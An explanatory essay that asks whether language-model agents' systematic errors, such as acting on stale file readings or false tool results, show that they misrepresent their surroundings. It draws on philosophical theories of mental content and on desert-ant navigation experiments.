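# Systematic errors of language-model agents as evidence that they misrepresent their environment

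## How language-model agents learn about their surroundings

A language-model agent is a computer program built around a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The program gives the model a goal, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results as text. People use agents to write software, search the web and run office systems, and in all of these tasks an agent can be wrong about the state of the things it is working on.

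Suppose an agent reads a code file, and a person then corrects one line by hand. When the person later asks for an unrelated change, the agent writes the file back with the old line in it. Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported losses of this kind. In one thread on Cursor's forum, *Editor can lose/overwrite code during iterative edits*, someone replied that this is "a known pattern". In another, *Need guidance on how to handle manual changes to files*, someone wrote that the agent usually doesn't know about a user's direct changes because they are not part of the chat session.

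The agent may have represented the file as still containing the old line, or a piece of software may have failed without anything in the system representing the file at all. Software failure is possible even in the reported cases. The user who received the "known pattern" reply also listed write operations that failed or hung, and a hung write can lose a correction without any error by the model. *Manual changes to files are not seen by agent*, a post on the forum of Replit, which also offers a coding agent, describes how a user told the agent to look at the file again and watched it open the file, but still got answers about the old version. The user suspected a cached copy, in which case the model correctly used the outdated text it was given.

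### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes in detail how Codex CLI, an agent that writes and edits software on the user's own machine, works. The user types a goal, such as a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness, which is the software around the model, adds this request to the end of a text that already contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the rules on which folders the agent may write to, and the name of the current folder. The whole text is called the context, and it is all the information the model has when it chooses its next action.

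The model uses the context to produce either a closing message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call. A tool call is a request to run a command, read a file, search the web or use another program. Here it would be a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, because the model cannot, then adds the output to the end of the context and sends the whole text back to the model, which again produces a closing message or a tool call. One request from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

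Codex sends the full context with each request so that OpenAI's servers need not store the conversation between rounds. Apart from what the model learned in training, all the information it has must therefore be in that text. To save computation, Codex also keeps the old context as an exact prefix of the new one, since the servers can reuse earlier computation only where the beginning of the text is unchanged. When the current folder changes during a session, Codex adds a message with the new folder at the end and leaves the earlier message unchanged. File contents read an hour earlier also stay in the context word for word, even if the file has since changed. Once the context passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, but this does not update old file contents.

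### What the harness lets through

The harness also determines how much information about the environment reaches the model, and in what form. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, when the agent fetches a web page, a separate model call usually extracts an answer from the page, and the main model receives only that answer. Anthropic calls the tool "lossy by design" and warns that a fact may be missing from the result only because the extraction request did not cover it. The harness also keeps each fetched page for 15 minutes by default, so fetching it again within that time can return the same copy.

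Some harnesses guard against the accident with the corrected line in the opening example. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that records when the agent reads each file. If the file has changed since then, the harness rejects the edit and instructs the agent to read the file again. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) has a similar rule. Claude Code used to reject all such edits. Recent versions allow an edit if the text to be replaced matches the file's current content exactly and unambiguously, and they add a note that the file has other changes. The accident could therefore happen only if the harness had no effective guard or the agent bypassed it, for example with a shell command.

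A guard that checks an agent's edits can block a bad edit, but it can't catch a wrong answer, because answering a question involves no edit. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of a small shop project in which orders above a threshold ship free. The agent reads a settings file where the threshold is 100, and someone then lowers it to 50 outside the agent's view. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that it does not qualify for free shipping.

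Liu and colleagues describe tool results as snapshots, and they define the trouble exactly. Before step *t*, the context is

Cₜ = (p, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the initial prompt, each *a* is an action and each *o* is the observation that came back. An observation from step *i* is stale at a later step *j* if it is still in the context and differs from what a fresh reading of the same source would return at *j*. In ordinary words, it was true when recorded and is false now.

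This definition compares only a text with a file, so it doesn't depend on what the model does. A context can contain stale text even when the agent makes no mistake, because the agent rereads the file before it answers. Liu and colleagues use a separate term, stale-observation failure, for the harmful case, in which the agent treats the old reading as current evidence and its output conflicts with the present state. Whether an agent literally "treats" anything as evidence is harder to determine than whether a line of text is out of date.

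### The true state and the estimate

Engineers had a formal picture of this predicament long before language models. It is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, trace to work by Åström in 1965. The world is in some true state *s*, which the agent cannot inspect. The agent takes an action *a*, the state may change, and the agent receives an observation *o* that reveals part of the new state. Since one observation is seldom enough, the agent needs an estimate *b*, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in, given the whole history *h* of actions and observations:

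bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | hₜ).

After each action the estimate changes in two stages. The agent first works out where the action has probably led, then weights each candidate state by how well it fits the new observation:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

Here *T* is the probability that action *a* turns state *s* into state *s′*, and *Z* is the probability of observing *o* once the world is in *s′*. The sign ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to one. Singh and colleagues point out that an ideal agent that has *b* can discard the history, because *b* contains everything in the history that bears on the choice of action.

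*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of agent errors by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), gives the hypothetical example of a command that turns off the lights 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves them on because of a network delay or system fault. If the lights were on before the command, the agent should estimate a 0.9 probability that they are now off. If the control program returns "done" whether or not the command worked, the reply carries no information and the estimate should stay at 0.9. If a light sensor that is correct 95 per cent of the time instead reports that the room is bright, the probability that the lights are off falls to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32. An agent that receives only "done" and proceeds as if the lights were certainly off is treating a probability of 0.9 as 1. When the command fails, that certainty is a mistake, while an estimate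 of 0.9 would not be, because it allows for failure.

Lin and colleagues place *b* at the centre of every agent's loop and call it the agent's "subjective understanding" of its environment, but most existing agents have no component that stores or updates such an estimate. According to *PABU* (2026), standard agents condition their actions directly on the full history, kept as a growing text. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes many agents as relying on the model to infer the estimate implicitly each time it reasons about the next action. The history of such an agent can contain both an old reading of a file and a newer one, with nothing to mark the old one as superseded.

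Some agents do keep an explicit estimate of their environment. Singh and colleagues train one model to maintain a list of short claims about the environment, each labeled on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown", and a second model to act on that list and the latest observation without the full history. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a separate program computes the probabilities and gives the language model only the result. An outsider can read these estimates and compare them with the actual environment. An ordinary agent provides only the record to inspect, and whether the model computes anything like *b* when it uses that record to choose its next action is an empirical question. Engineers call *b* a "belief state", but whether an agent that has one believes anything is a separate question.

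### Four ways the record and the world come apart

An agent's environment can change, as in the cases of the corrected line and the shop's threshold, and the change need not come from another person. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when someone restores an agent's files to an earlier version after a mistake. The record still lists the actions that followed that version, but their effects no longer exist. Keeping the record unaltered can mislead the agent, while deleting it removes the evidence of what had already failed.

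An agent can misread a result, drawing the wrong conclusion from text that is accurate and up to date. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) sorted 142 failed agent runs by the first step that went wrong. One category covers errors in comparing or ranking the information that tools had returned, and another covers agents that misunderstood their own position in the environment.

Sometimes a tool returns a false result. Until a recent version, Claude Code's search tool returned "No files found" when it had rejected the search pattern as invalid, even if the files contained the text. An agent that concluded from this that a function did not exist would have reasoned well from false information. Anthropic has also fixed a fault that could pass an error message from an overloaded server to the model as if it were the content of a web page. The "done" that follows a failed command to the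 lights is another false result.

Some errors begin with a false starting assumption. Coding agents start each session by reading an instruction file in which developers describe how the project works. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examines files that no longer match the code, such as one that prescribes a way of printing messages that no existing module still uses. The agent reads the false statement before it looks at anything else, and the statement carries more authority than the code because the harness presents the file as an instruction and the code only as tool output.

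Misreading differs from the other cases, in which the context already contains false text and an agent that follows it faithfully will go wrong even if every part works correctly. When an agent misreads a result, the error arises somewhere between the text and the action, where the record does not show it.

### A false picture or a breakdown

A hiker steers by an old map that shows a bridge a flood has since carried away. The map serves as a representation, which is a state that stands for some condition and guides behaviour because it stands for that condition. In an agent, the state would have to be internal. The content of a representation is the condition that must hold for it to be correct, in this case that there is a bridge at a particular bend in the river. An agent misrepresents something when the content of the representation it uses to track that thing is false of it. The hiker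 would also fail to cross if she slipped on a wet stone and turned back, or if rain had made the map unreadable, but false content would not explain those failures.

A belief is a representation that its owner takes as true and that combines with goals and other beliefs to guide many kinds of action. A hiker who believes there is a bridge ahead, for example, leaves her rope at home, tells a friend when to expect her and plans lunch on the far bank. A map of the bridge does not guide action in this way by itself, and neither does the text in an agent's context. An agent misrepresents a file only if something inside the model stands for the file's condition and guides what the agent does next.

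Researchers cannot read that inner state directly, so they use probes to estimate what a model takes to be true. Some probes involve asking the model questions. Others decode its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text. Both kinds of evidence need careful interpretation. The model generates its answer to a question from the same context as its other outputs, so the answer may repeat a line in the record without showing what guides the agent's actions.

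Many philosophers hold that a system represents the world only if it can misrepresent it, so an agent's errors bear on whether it represents its surroundings. But things can malfunction without representing anything, as a jammed lock does. Suppose a user corrects a line in a file that an agent is editing, and the old line later reappears. The agent may have acted on its earlier reading of the file, or the text editor may never have saved the correction. The user cannot tell which happened from the file alone. The question is when an agent's errors show that it misrepresents its surroundings and when they show only that something malfunctioned.

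## Why philosophers link representation to error

Smoke over a forest is a sign of fire, and it cannot be a false one. If someone takes mist for smoke and calls the fire brigade, only the caller has made a mistake. But if a person says "the forest is on fire" when there is no fire, the sentence is false, even though it still means that the forest is on fire.

Philosophers call the connection between smoke and fire natural meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with a patient named Colleen. If her spots mean measles in this sense, she has measles. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles", however, means the same thing whether or not she has measles. Thoughts are like the sentence in this respect, because people can think things that are false. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, makes a similar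 distinction, using "information" for whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history. Unlike a representation, which can be false, information in this sense is always true. On this usage, a liar misrepresents the world but does not give anyone false information.

Müller uses an Australian joke to show that a representation needs more than information. A stone called the Weather Rock hangs from a tree at a club in St Kilda West, beside a sign saying that it is raining when the rock is wet and windy when the rock swings. The rock carries information about the weather, much as a thermometer does, and it expands and contracts with the temperature. But people make thermometers to show the temperature, so a thermometer can give a wrong reading, whereas an ordinary rock that stays dry in the rain because someone holds an umbrella over it has not given a wrong reading.

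Suppose a mental state stands for all cats and nothing else. Applying it to a dog must then be a mistake, because otherwise the state would stand for dogs too. So if a state has a definite content, it must be possible, in some circumstances, to apply it wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* cites Paul Grice's 1957 work as a source of the view that this capacity for error is essential to genuine representation.

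An account of representation has to explain what makes a state false rather than a true sign of something else. The simplest account, that a state represents whatever causes it, cannot do this. If a person glimpses a crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat, the paper caused the person's "cat" state. By this rule, the paper is one of the things that state represents, so the person was right. The same reasoning makes every apparent error a correct representation.

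### A bacterium and a bar magnet

Fred Dretske, an American philosopher who had tried to explain content by way of information, took up the difficulty in a 1986 paper called "Misrepresentation". His starting point was a strict version of the relation between smoke and fire, which he called indication. A state R indicates a condition C if, given certain background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1.

Indication leaves no room for error, because whenever a state indicates a condition C, C is the case. In a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates a visitor. If squirrels began to set the bells off too, a ringing bell would no longer indicate a visitor. Dretske proposed that a state represents C when it has the function of indicating C. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it stops, and a state can likewise have the function of indicating C even when it fails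 to do so. It can therefore represent C when C is not the case.

Dretske then looked for an example in nature, where no designer or reader supplies the function. Oxygen-rich water kills some ocean bacteria. These bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that align them with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards the north, so bacteria that follow it north swim down into sediment with little oxygen. A person with a bar magnet can lead them up to the surface, where they die. Dretske was searching for "nature's way of making a mistake", and the misdirected bacteria seemed to be an example.

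But he did not accept the example as it stood, because there are two ways to describe the function of the magnetosomes. If their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, the bar magnet makes them give a false signal. If it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the signal is correct, since the field near a bar magnet points that way. The history of the species does not settle which description is right, because the ancestors of these bacteria reached the sediment by following the field, so natural selection favoured indicating both. The bacterium dies either way, but whether it also got something wrong depends on which function the magnetosomes have.

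Giving the bacteria a second sense would not by itself solve the problem. If they could also detect dim light, one could say that their internal state had the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light", and a bar magnet would still produce no error. Dretske appealed to learning to solve this. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing, there is no finished list of nearby signals that its state could stand for, so the state must stand for the distant thing. Barry Loewer objected in 1987 that learning stops when the creature dies, which completes the list. The requirement also seems to rule out error in any sensory system that works without learning. By 1988 Dretske had dropped learning as a condition for having content, though he kept it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

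The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the same question arises for human sight, so we can't avoid it just by saying that bacteria represent nothing. A person who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object at a distance, and so walks over and sits on it. Light from the chair and a pattern of firing in the retina come between the chair and the thought, and they are also reliable signs of chairs. A theory has to explain why the thought is about the chair and not about the light or the retinal firing.

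### Horse, or cow on a dark night

Jerry Fodor gave the general difficulty its best-known form in a 1984 paper. It is now called the disjunction problem, a disjunction being a statement joined by "or". In the usual example, someone looks out of a window on a dark night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. Horses and cows on dark nights both cause the same state in the viewer's head. Either that state means "horse" and the viewer has made a mistake, or it means "horse or cow on a dark night" and the viewer is right.

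Some invented numbers show why information cannot decide between the two. Say that the viewer sees 200 animals through the window over a year: 90 horses, 100 cows in daylight and 10 cows on dark nights. The state R occurs for every horse and every cow on a dark night, and for no cow in daylight. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures what one thing reveals about another by their mutual information,

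I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once Y is known. Unlike Dretske's indication, this measure tolerates exceptions. The uncertainty over whether an animal is a horse is 0.99 bits at the outset and 0.23 bits once one knows whether R occurred, so R carries 0.76 bits of information about horses. For "horse or cow on a dark night" the uncertainty starts at 1 bit and drops to zero, so R carries the full bit.

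If a state represents the condition it carries the most information about, then the state here has the content with "or" in it, and by that content the viewer was right all 200 times. The result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen, because we can always improve the match by adding the occasions of error to the condition, until no errors remain.

### What could make the cow a mistake

Fodor first published his own solution, a theory known as asymmetric dependence, in 1987. Horses cause R, and so do cows on dark nights, but the cows cause R only because horses do, since the viewer mistakes them for horses. If horses stopped causing R, the cows would stop as well. But if floodlights in the field kept cows from causing R, horses would still cause it. On Fodor's theory, R means "horse" if it is a law that horses cause R and if every other cause of R depends on that law in this one-sided way.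 The dependence must hold at a single time and not just be a matter of history. Otherwise the theory would have trouble with Pavlov's dog, whose saliva does not mean food even though the dog salivates at a bell only because it first salivated at food.

Critics ask what could make the dependence one-sided. R is physically an event among nerve cells, and a well-placed electrode could trigger it even if horses never did. Most states will likewise have some cause that does not depend on the things they represent, so the theory will not apply to them. The explanation above is also circular, because saying that the viewer *mistakes* the cow for a horse assumes that R means "horse", which is what Fodor set out to explain.

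Ruth Millikan looks instead at whatever uses the state, which she calls its consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the consumers are the other beavers, which dive. For Millikan, the meaning of the splash depends on what had to be true on the past occasions when diving helped beavers survive and so kept the practice going. There had to be danger, so the splash means danger, even though beavers also dive at many false alarms. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same analysis to monkeys' alarm calls, where the responding monkeys' behaviour determines the conditions under which a call is true. On this approach the bacterium did make an error, since its ancestors benefited from swimming along the field only when doing so took them to water with little oxygen. The viewer's response to the cow is also an error, if learning can confer functions as evolution can, and if R persisted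 in him because it sent him out with a halter when there was a horse to catch.

The main objection to Millikan's theory is that the benefit that determines what a state represents may lie in something the creature cannot detect. Paul Pietroski imagined a colour-blind species, the kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state in response to red. The kimu that have it enjoy the sight, and climb a hill each morning to see the red of the sunrise. This happens to keep them safe from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", because the absence of snorf is what helped. Pietroski found this absurd, since the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk towards a red flag planted in the middle of a pack of them. Millikan accepts the consequence, and replies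 that creatures must be able to represent properties that do not directly affect their senses, since a tortoise can hardly *see* that a plant is nutritious.

The dispute affects which events count as errors. Frogs snap at anything small, dark and moving. For Millikan, the frog's state means "frog food", so a frog that snaps at a pellet is in error. Karen Neander also starts from biological function, but she ties content to the causes that a sense organ evolved to respond to. For her, the state means roughly "something small, dark and moving", which is true of the pellet, so the frog makes no error. Her account does count it as an error when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark.

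Teleosemantic accounts have another drawback. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, credits them with an advantage in explaining how error is possible, but notes the controversial consequence that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts. Two physically identical creatures could differ in what they represent because their ancestors had different lives. For a language model, the obvious candidate for such a history is training.

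Robert Cummins distinguishes the content of a representation from its target, the thing somebody or something applies it to on a given occasion. An error is a mismatch between the two. In the case of the paper blowing down the street, the content is "cat" and the target is the paper. The hiker's old map shows a bridge, so it is wrong when she uses it to cross the river today, but it would be correct for a historian studying the valley before the flood. A stale reading of a file fits this description well, because its content stays the same and the error arises when someone applies it to the file as it is now.

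Cummins describes error but does not explain why the state has the content "cat" or why the target was the paper rather than the light coming off it. He seems to let functions determine targets, although he criticizes the idea of biological purpose that Millikan and Dretske rely on. If functions do determine targets, the earlier question about the bacterium returns, because we can take its target to be either the oxygen in the water or the direction of the field.

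None of these theories has won general agreement. A reader's comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about how to interpret the internals of neural networks, offers a more practical test for the cow example. The test is what the viewer expects to see when somebody points a flashlight at the animal. If the viewer considers brown fur and white fur with black spots equally likely, then "horse or cow at night" may be a fair description of what the state means. If the viewer confidently expects a horse and the light shows a cow, the viewer was wrong. The test doesn't explain what gives a state its content, because the expectation of brown fur must have content too, but it does give the two hypotheses different observable consequences.

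Expectations matter even more when an error is constant. Angela Mendelovici argues that a representation could be wrong in the same way every time, which she calls reliable misrepresentation. For example, people might represent certain objects as intrinsically heavy, when no object has that property. The same objects would always trigger this representation, so there would be no correct uses to compare with the wrong ones. The false content would still show in their conclusions about other situations, such as that the objects would be just as hard to lift on the moon.

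### Harding's criteria and the reversed map

Researchers who study the insides of language models often look for a pattern of activations that appears when, and only when, the input involves some feature such as horses. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out that if a network sometimes mistakes cows at night for horses, its horse pattern will also appear for those cows and fail this test. The researcher may then conclude that the pattern stands for a mixture of unrelated things, when it stands for horses and the network is sometimes wrong.

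In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for when a language-processing system's activations represent a property, and Yetman quotes them in full. The activations that the system computes while performing a task must bear information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations on some input to misrepresent the property.

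Suppose a translation network has a pattern of activations that usually accompanies verbs, and later stages of the network use this pattern to choose a translation. In the sentence "The old man the boats", the verb is "man". If the pattern is missing for "man" and the pattern stands for verbs, the network has misrepresented the word. If the pattern stands for "verb that also looks like one at first reading", the network has not misrepresented it. Both descriptions are compatible with the criteria of information and use. Only the third criterion requires the researcher to commit to a content that the network could get wrong.

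Yetman leaves that criterion out of his own account. He holds that an internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind the behaviour. Behaviour is robust when it persists through small changes in circumstances. In his example, a person who can use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk is not exploiting its information about the streets, whereas someone who can navigate with it is. He offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient but takes no position on whether all of them are necessary.

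Yetman disputes the reason for including error among the criteria for diagnosing representation. Harding, like the philosopher Nicholas Shea, wants correct representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. Yetman replies that the same representation can lead to either, depending on the procedure that uses it. If he lines up the compass rose on his map with a real compass, he will reliably reach his destination, but if he lines it up the opposite way, he will reliably get lost. Different representations can also lead to the same result. If a map showed the highways of Toronto correctly and everything else wrongly, a driver who kept to the highways would do as well with it as with a perfect map. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves, and that the criteria for diagnosing representation need not include misrepresentation.

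The two maps show that we cannot infer from an agent's failure that the representation behind it was false. A model could represent a file perfectly accurately and still write the wrong line into it, because of what later stages of processing do with that representation. We also cannot infer from a finished task that the agent represented its surroundings correctly, since the task may not have depended on the parts it had wrong, just as a driver with a faulty map may arrive by keeping to the highways.

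The maps count less clearly against Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible in principle. Both maps meet it. The accurate map would be false if the printer had put a street in the wrong place, and that is still so when its owner holds it backwards. The highway map is false about most of the city. Yetman calls it mostly inaccurate, which it can be only if it represents the streets it gets wrong. The examples show that misrepresentation and failure can occur without each other, but not that something can represent without being able to misrepresent.

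Yetman has a better case on diagnosis. A possibility in principle is hard to measure, and a researcher who has shown that a network carries and uses some information may think there is nothing left to test. But his four conditions have trouble with the example of the animals outside the window. The viewer's state carries information about horses, and also about things that are either horses or cows on dark nights. It causes the same trips to the field with a halter whichever of these is its content. The viewer's failure with the cows cannot rule out the second content, because Yetman allows that a representation may lead to robust failure. So both contents appear to meet his conditions, and if the second is correct, the viewer never misrepresents anything. Yetman may not mind this, since he leaves open what language models represent and argues only that some of their behaviour depends on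 representations. His conditions may be enough for that purpose, but they are not enough to decide whether an agent misrepresents a file, because that depends on which content its state has.

In a footnote he adds that knowledge is a representational state that cannot be false, since nobody can know what isn't so. This shows less than it seems to. Someone who knows that a bridge is standing would have had the same thought, and been wrong, if a flood had carried the bridge away during the night. People would then no longer call it knowledge, but the thought could have been false all along. (Philosophers who hold that knowledge is a mental state in its own right, and not a belief that meets further conditions, would resist this answer.)

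### Prism glasses and the limits of information

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation and sorts the usages into three levels. At the most permissive level, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The middle level requires the information to be useful for the system's goals or stored in a form the system could use. The third level requires the state to actually affect what the system does. The paper does not rank the levels, and it recommends different ones for different research projects.

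Philosophers use an example to show what information alone leaves out. One person sees normally, and another wears prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer, at least at first, reaches to the left for things that are on the right. A natural explanation is that the wearer's visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet both people's visual states carry the same amount of information about the location of objects.

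Suppose a cup is equally likely to be at any of four positions, numbered −2, −1, 1 and 2 from far left to far right. When the cup is at position x, the viewer's internal state is x without the glasses and −x with glasses that swap left and right. In both cases the state determines where the cup is, so it carries 2 bits of information about the position, as it would under any one-to-one relabelling of the positions. But a hand that moves to the position given by the state finds the cup without the glasses and misses it with them. To call the state with the glasses an error, one needs to know what the state is for or how the rest of the body uses it.

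At their middle level, Baker and colleagues take the standard of correctness from the task. People often see faces in electric outlets. Suppose a region of the brain that responds to faces reacted to outlets in exactly the same way. Going by information alone, its activity would represent "faces or outlets" without error. If the task is to identify other human beings, however, responding to an outlet is an error. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher has to choose the task, and that the approach offers no way to settle a disagreement between researchers who choose differently. Dretske had the same problem with the bacterium.

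Some philosophers suggest explaining a particular mistake by working backwards from it. When a person or a robot closes a hand on thin air, some internal state probably affected the movement as if an object had been there. The researcher looks for that state and needs causal evidence that it had this effect. With language models, this means intervening on an internal state and checking that the output changes as it should if the state has the content the researcher proposes. If a researcher can read the information from a state but the state has no influence on the output, it does not explain the mistake.

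Baker and colleagues also describe the prism glasses in a second way, in which the wearer's visual system still has usable information about the cup but uses it wrongly to guide reaching. They call this misuse and treat it as another kind of misrepresentation. Yetman's backwards map has the same structure, though he calls the map accurate. The choice of word may not matter much, but wrong content and misused content need different repairs. Correcting an agent's internal state should correct its behaviour if the state has the wrong content, whereas if the content is right and a later step reverses it, that step needs fixing.

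### From possible error to observed error

It may well be that anything that represents the world must also be able to misrepresent it, and Yetman's maps do not show otherwise. But it does not follow that everything that goes wrong represents the world. A jammed lock fails at its function, but by Dretske's standards that function is to hold a door shut, not to indicate anything.

An error that somebody has actually observed is evidence, and how much it is worth depends on what else could have produced it. In terms of probability, it supports the hypothesis of a false representation to the extent that

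P(error | false representation) / P(error | rival explanation)

is greater than one. For the old line of code that reappears after a user's correction, the ratio is close to one, because an agent with a false picture of the file and an editor that never saved the correction would both produce it. The reappearance by itself therefore gives almost no support to either explanation. A hundred such reappearances would do no better if the editor fails to save every time.

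A broken part is only one alternative to misrepresentation as an explanation of an agent's error. The agent's state could be accurate and a later step could misuse it, as with the backwards map. Or the state could correctly represent something else, as with the bacterium that follows the local magnetic field perfectly and dies. Donald Davidson and Colin Allen require that a creature be able to notice its own mistakes, which is more demanding than making them. But even the weaker claim that an agent misrepresented the file needs an observation that would have been different if the file had simply failed to save.

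## What the displaced desert ant shows, and four checks on an error

*Cataglyphis fortis* is an ant that lives on the salt pans of North Africa, where the ground is flat and almost bare. A forager leaves the nest alone and wanders, sometimes for more than a hundred metres, until it finds a dead insect. Then it runs home in a straight line to a tiny hole in the ground. It can do this because it keeps track of its position as it walks, taking its direction from the sky and its distance mainly from its own steps. Biologists call this path integration, and they call its result, the direction and distance back to the nest, the home vector. If the stretches of the outward walk are d₁, d₂, … dₙ, each an arrow with a length and a direction, then the home vector should be

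h = −(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

An ant that has walked 3 metres east and 4 metres north from its nest should run 5 metres roughly southwest to get home. The ant works out this distance and direction, called its home vector, only from its own walking. If somebody picks the ant up and carries it, its home vector stays the same although the way home has changed.

In *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, Collett, Collett and Wehner (1999) trained ants to walk from their nest to a feeder along a 15-metre channel, from which they could see the sky but not the landscape. The researchers then took ants from the feeder, released them one at a time on open ground elsewhere and recorded each ant's path across a painted grid. The 21 ants ran parallel to the channel, in the direction that would have led from the feeder to the nest. They went 11.10 metres on average before they began to search for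 the nest.

An experiment in *Calibration processes in desert ant navigation* (Wehner, Gallizzi and colleagues, 2002) illustrates the mistake. The researchers caught each ant at a feeder 5 metres south of the nest, carried it 7.5 metres east in a covered tube and let it go. The nest was now 9 metres to the northwest, but on its first run the ant headed north and searched at a spot 7.5 metres east of the nest. The nest would have been at that spot if it had been moved the same way as the ant.

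The displaced ants ran steadily to one wrong place, which anyone who knew the feeder's position and the distance of the move could have predicted. An ant injured by the handling might have limped or stood still, and an ant with no information about the nest might have started searching where it was put down.

### Stilts and stumps

In 2006 biologists from the universities of Ulm and Zürich made ants misjudge the distance instead of the starting point. The biologists trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel to a feeder. They then lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles as stilts, and shortened others' by cutting them off in the middle of the shin. Each ant then received a piece of food and headed home along a longer, parallel channel with no nest in it. The biologists noted where it stopped running straight and began to pace back and forth. Each group had 25 ants, and the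 distances below are medians.

| Legs on the way home | Average stride | Run home just after the change | Later run, after walking out on the same legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 14.8 mm | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 13.0 mm | 10.20 m | – |
| Stumps | 8.6 mm | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

An ant with normal legs needs about 770 strides to walk 10 metres. If it takes the same number of strides home, it should cover about 11.4 metres on stilts and 6.6 metres on stumps. Both groups erred in the predicted direction, but while the ants on stumps came fairly close to the predicted distance, those on stilts went well beyond it. The researchers pointed out that stride length also depends on walking speed, and that the glue and bristles had slowed the ants on stilts. Adjusting for this raised the prediction to 14.25 metres, but the adjustment relied on a guess about how fast the ants would otherwise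 have walked. In a more careful study the following year, the ants still overshot and undershot by more than predicted from their strides.

The remaining gap may arise because the ants also measure distance by sight. An ant on stumps is closer to the ground, so the ground seems to pass faster beneath it, and an ant that used this visual flow as a second measure of distance would stop even sooner. An ant on stilts would go even further. According to the 2007 study, a large effect of this kind is unlikely, but the later *Two distance memories in desert ants* treats strides and visual flow as two established measures of distance in these ants.

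Other explanations fit the results less well. If the ants had timed their walk, those on stilts, which moved slightly slower than normal ants, would have stopped at about 9.5 metres. If the operation had only weakened the ants, both groups should have stopped short. The last column of the table is the strongest evidence against a general impairment. The same ants went back to the nest, walked out to the feeder again on their altered legs, and then judged the distance home almost perfectly. They were wrong only when their strides on the way out differed in length from their strides on the way back.

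### Why the errors are informative

An undisturbed ant's return to its nest fits many hypotheses about what guides it. It could be following a smell, recognising the place, or running north for ten metres, for 770 strides or for half a minute. The cow on a dark night raises the same problem, but here biologists can control the conditions. They separate the hypotheses by creating situations in which these strategies would lead the ant to different places. Carrying the ant separates the location of the nest from the end of the home vector, and putting it on stilts separates a distance in metres from a number of strides.

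The stilts experiment shows that the ant keeps track of its strides, but its internal state may be about something else. One could say that the state stands for a number of strides, and that the ant on stilts took exactly the right number. On that description the ant is no more mistaken than the bacterium that follows a bar magnet, and we need a theory of content to rule that description out. But the experiment does show that the state doesn't stand for how long the walk took or where the nest actually is.

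Andel and Wehner (2004), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, ruled out another candidate, a map. They let ants follow a familiar route, marked by landmarks, from the feeder to the nest, then made them repeat it after they had arrived. The ants' path integration kept running during these extra trips, so the home vector ended up pointing beyond the nest. The ants then ran away from the nest. An ant that remembered "the nest is always south of the feeder" would not have done this.

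Some of the ants' errors recur without coming from any particular false record. After a winding walk, ants head slightly to one side of the nest even if nobody has moved them. Müller and Wehner (1988), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, inferred from these small deviations that the ants use a simpler approximation instead of adding up the stretches of their walk exactly, as the formula above does. An error of this kind is systematic, which means that it recurs in the same direction under the same conditions. A content-specific error is a systematic error that can be predicted from one particular false content and changes when that content changes. The displaced ant's run to the wrong spot is content-specific, whereas the deviation after a winding walk depends on the shape of the route and would affect any ant that used the same approximation.

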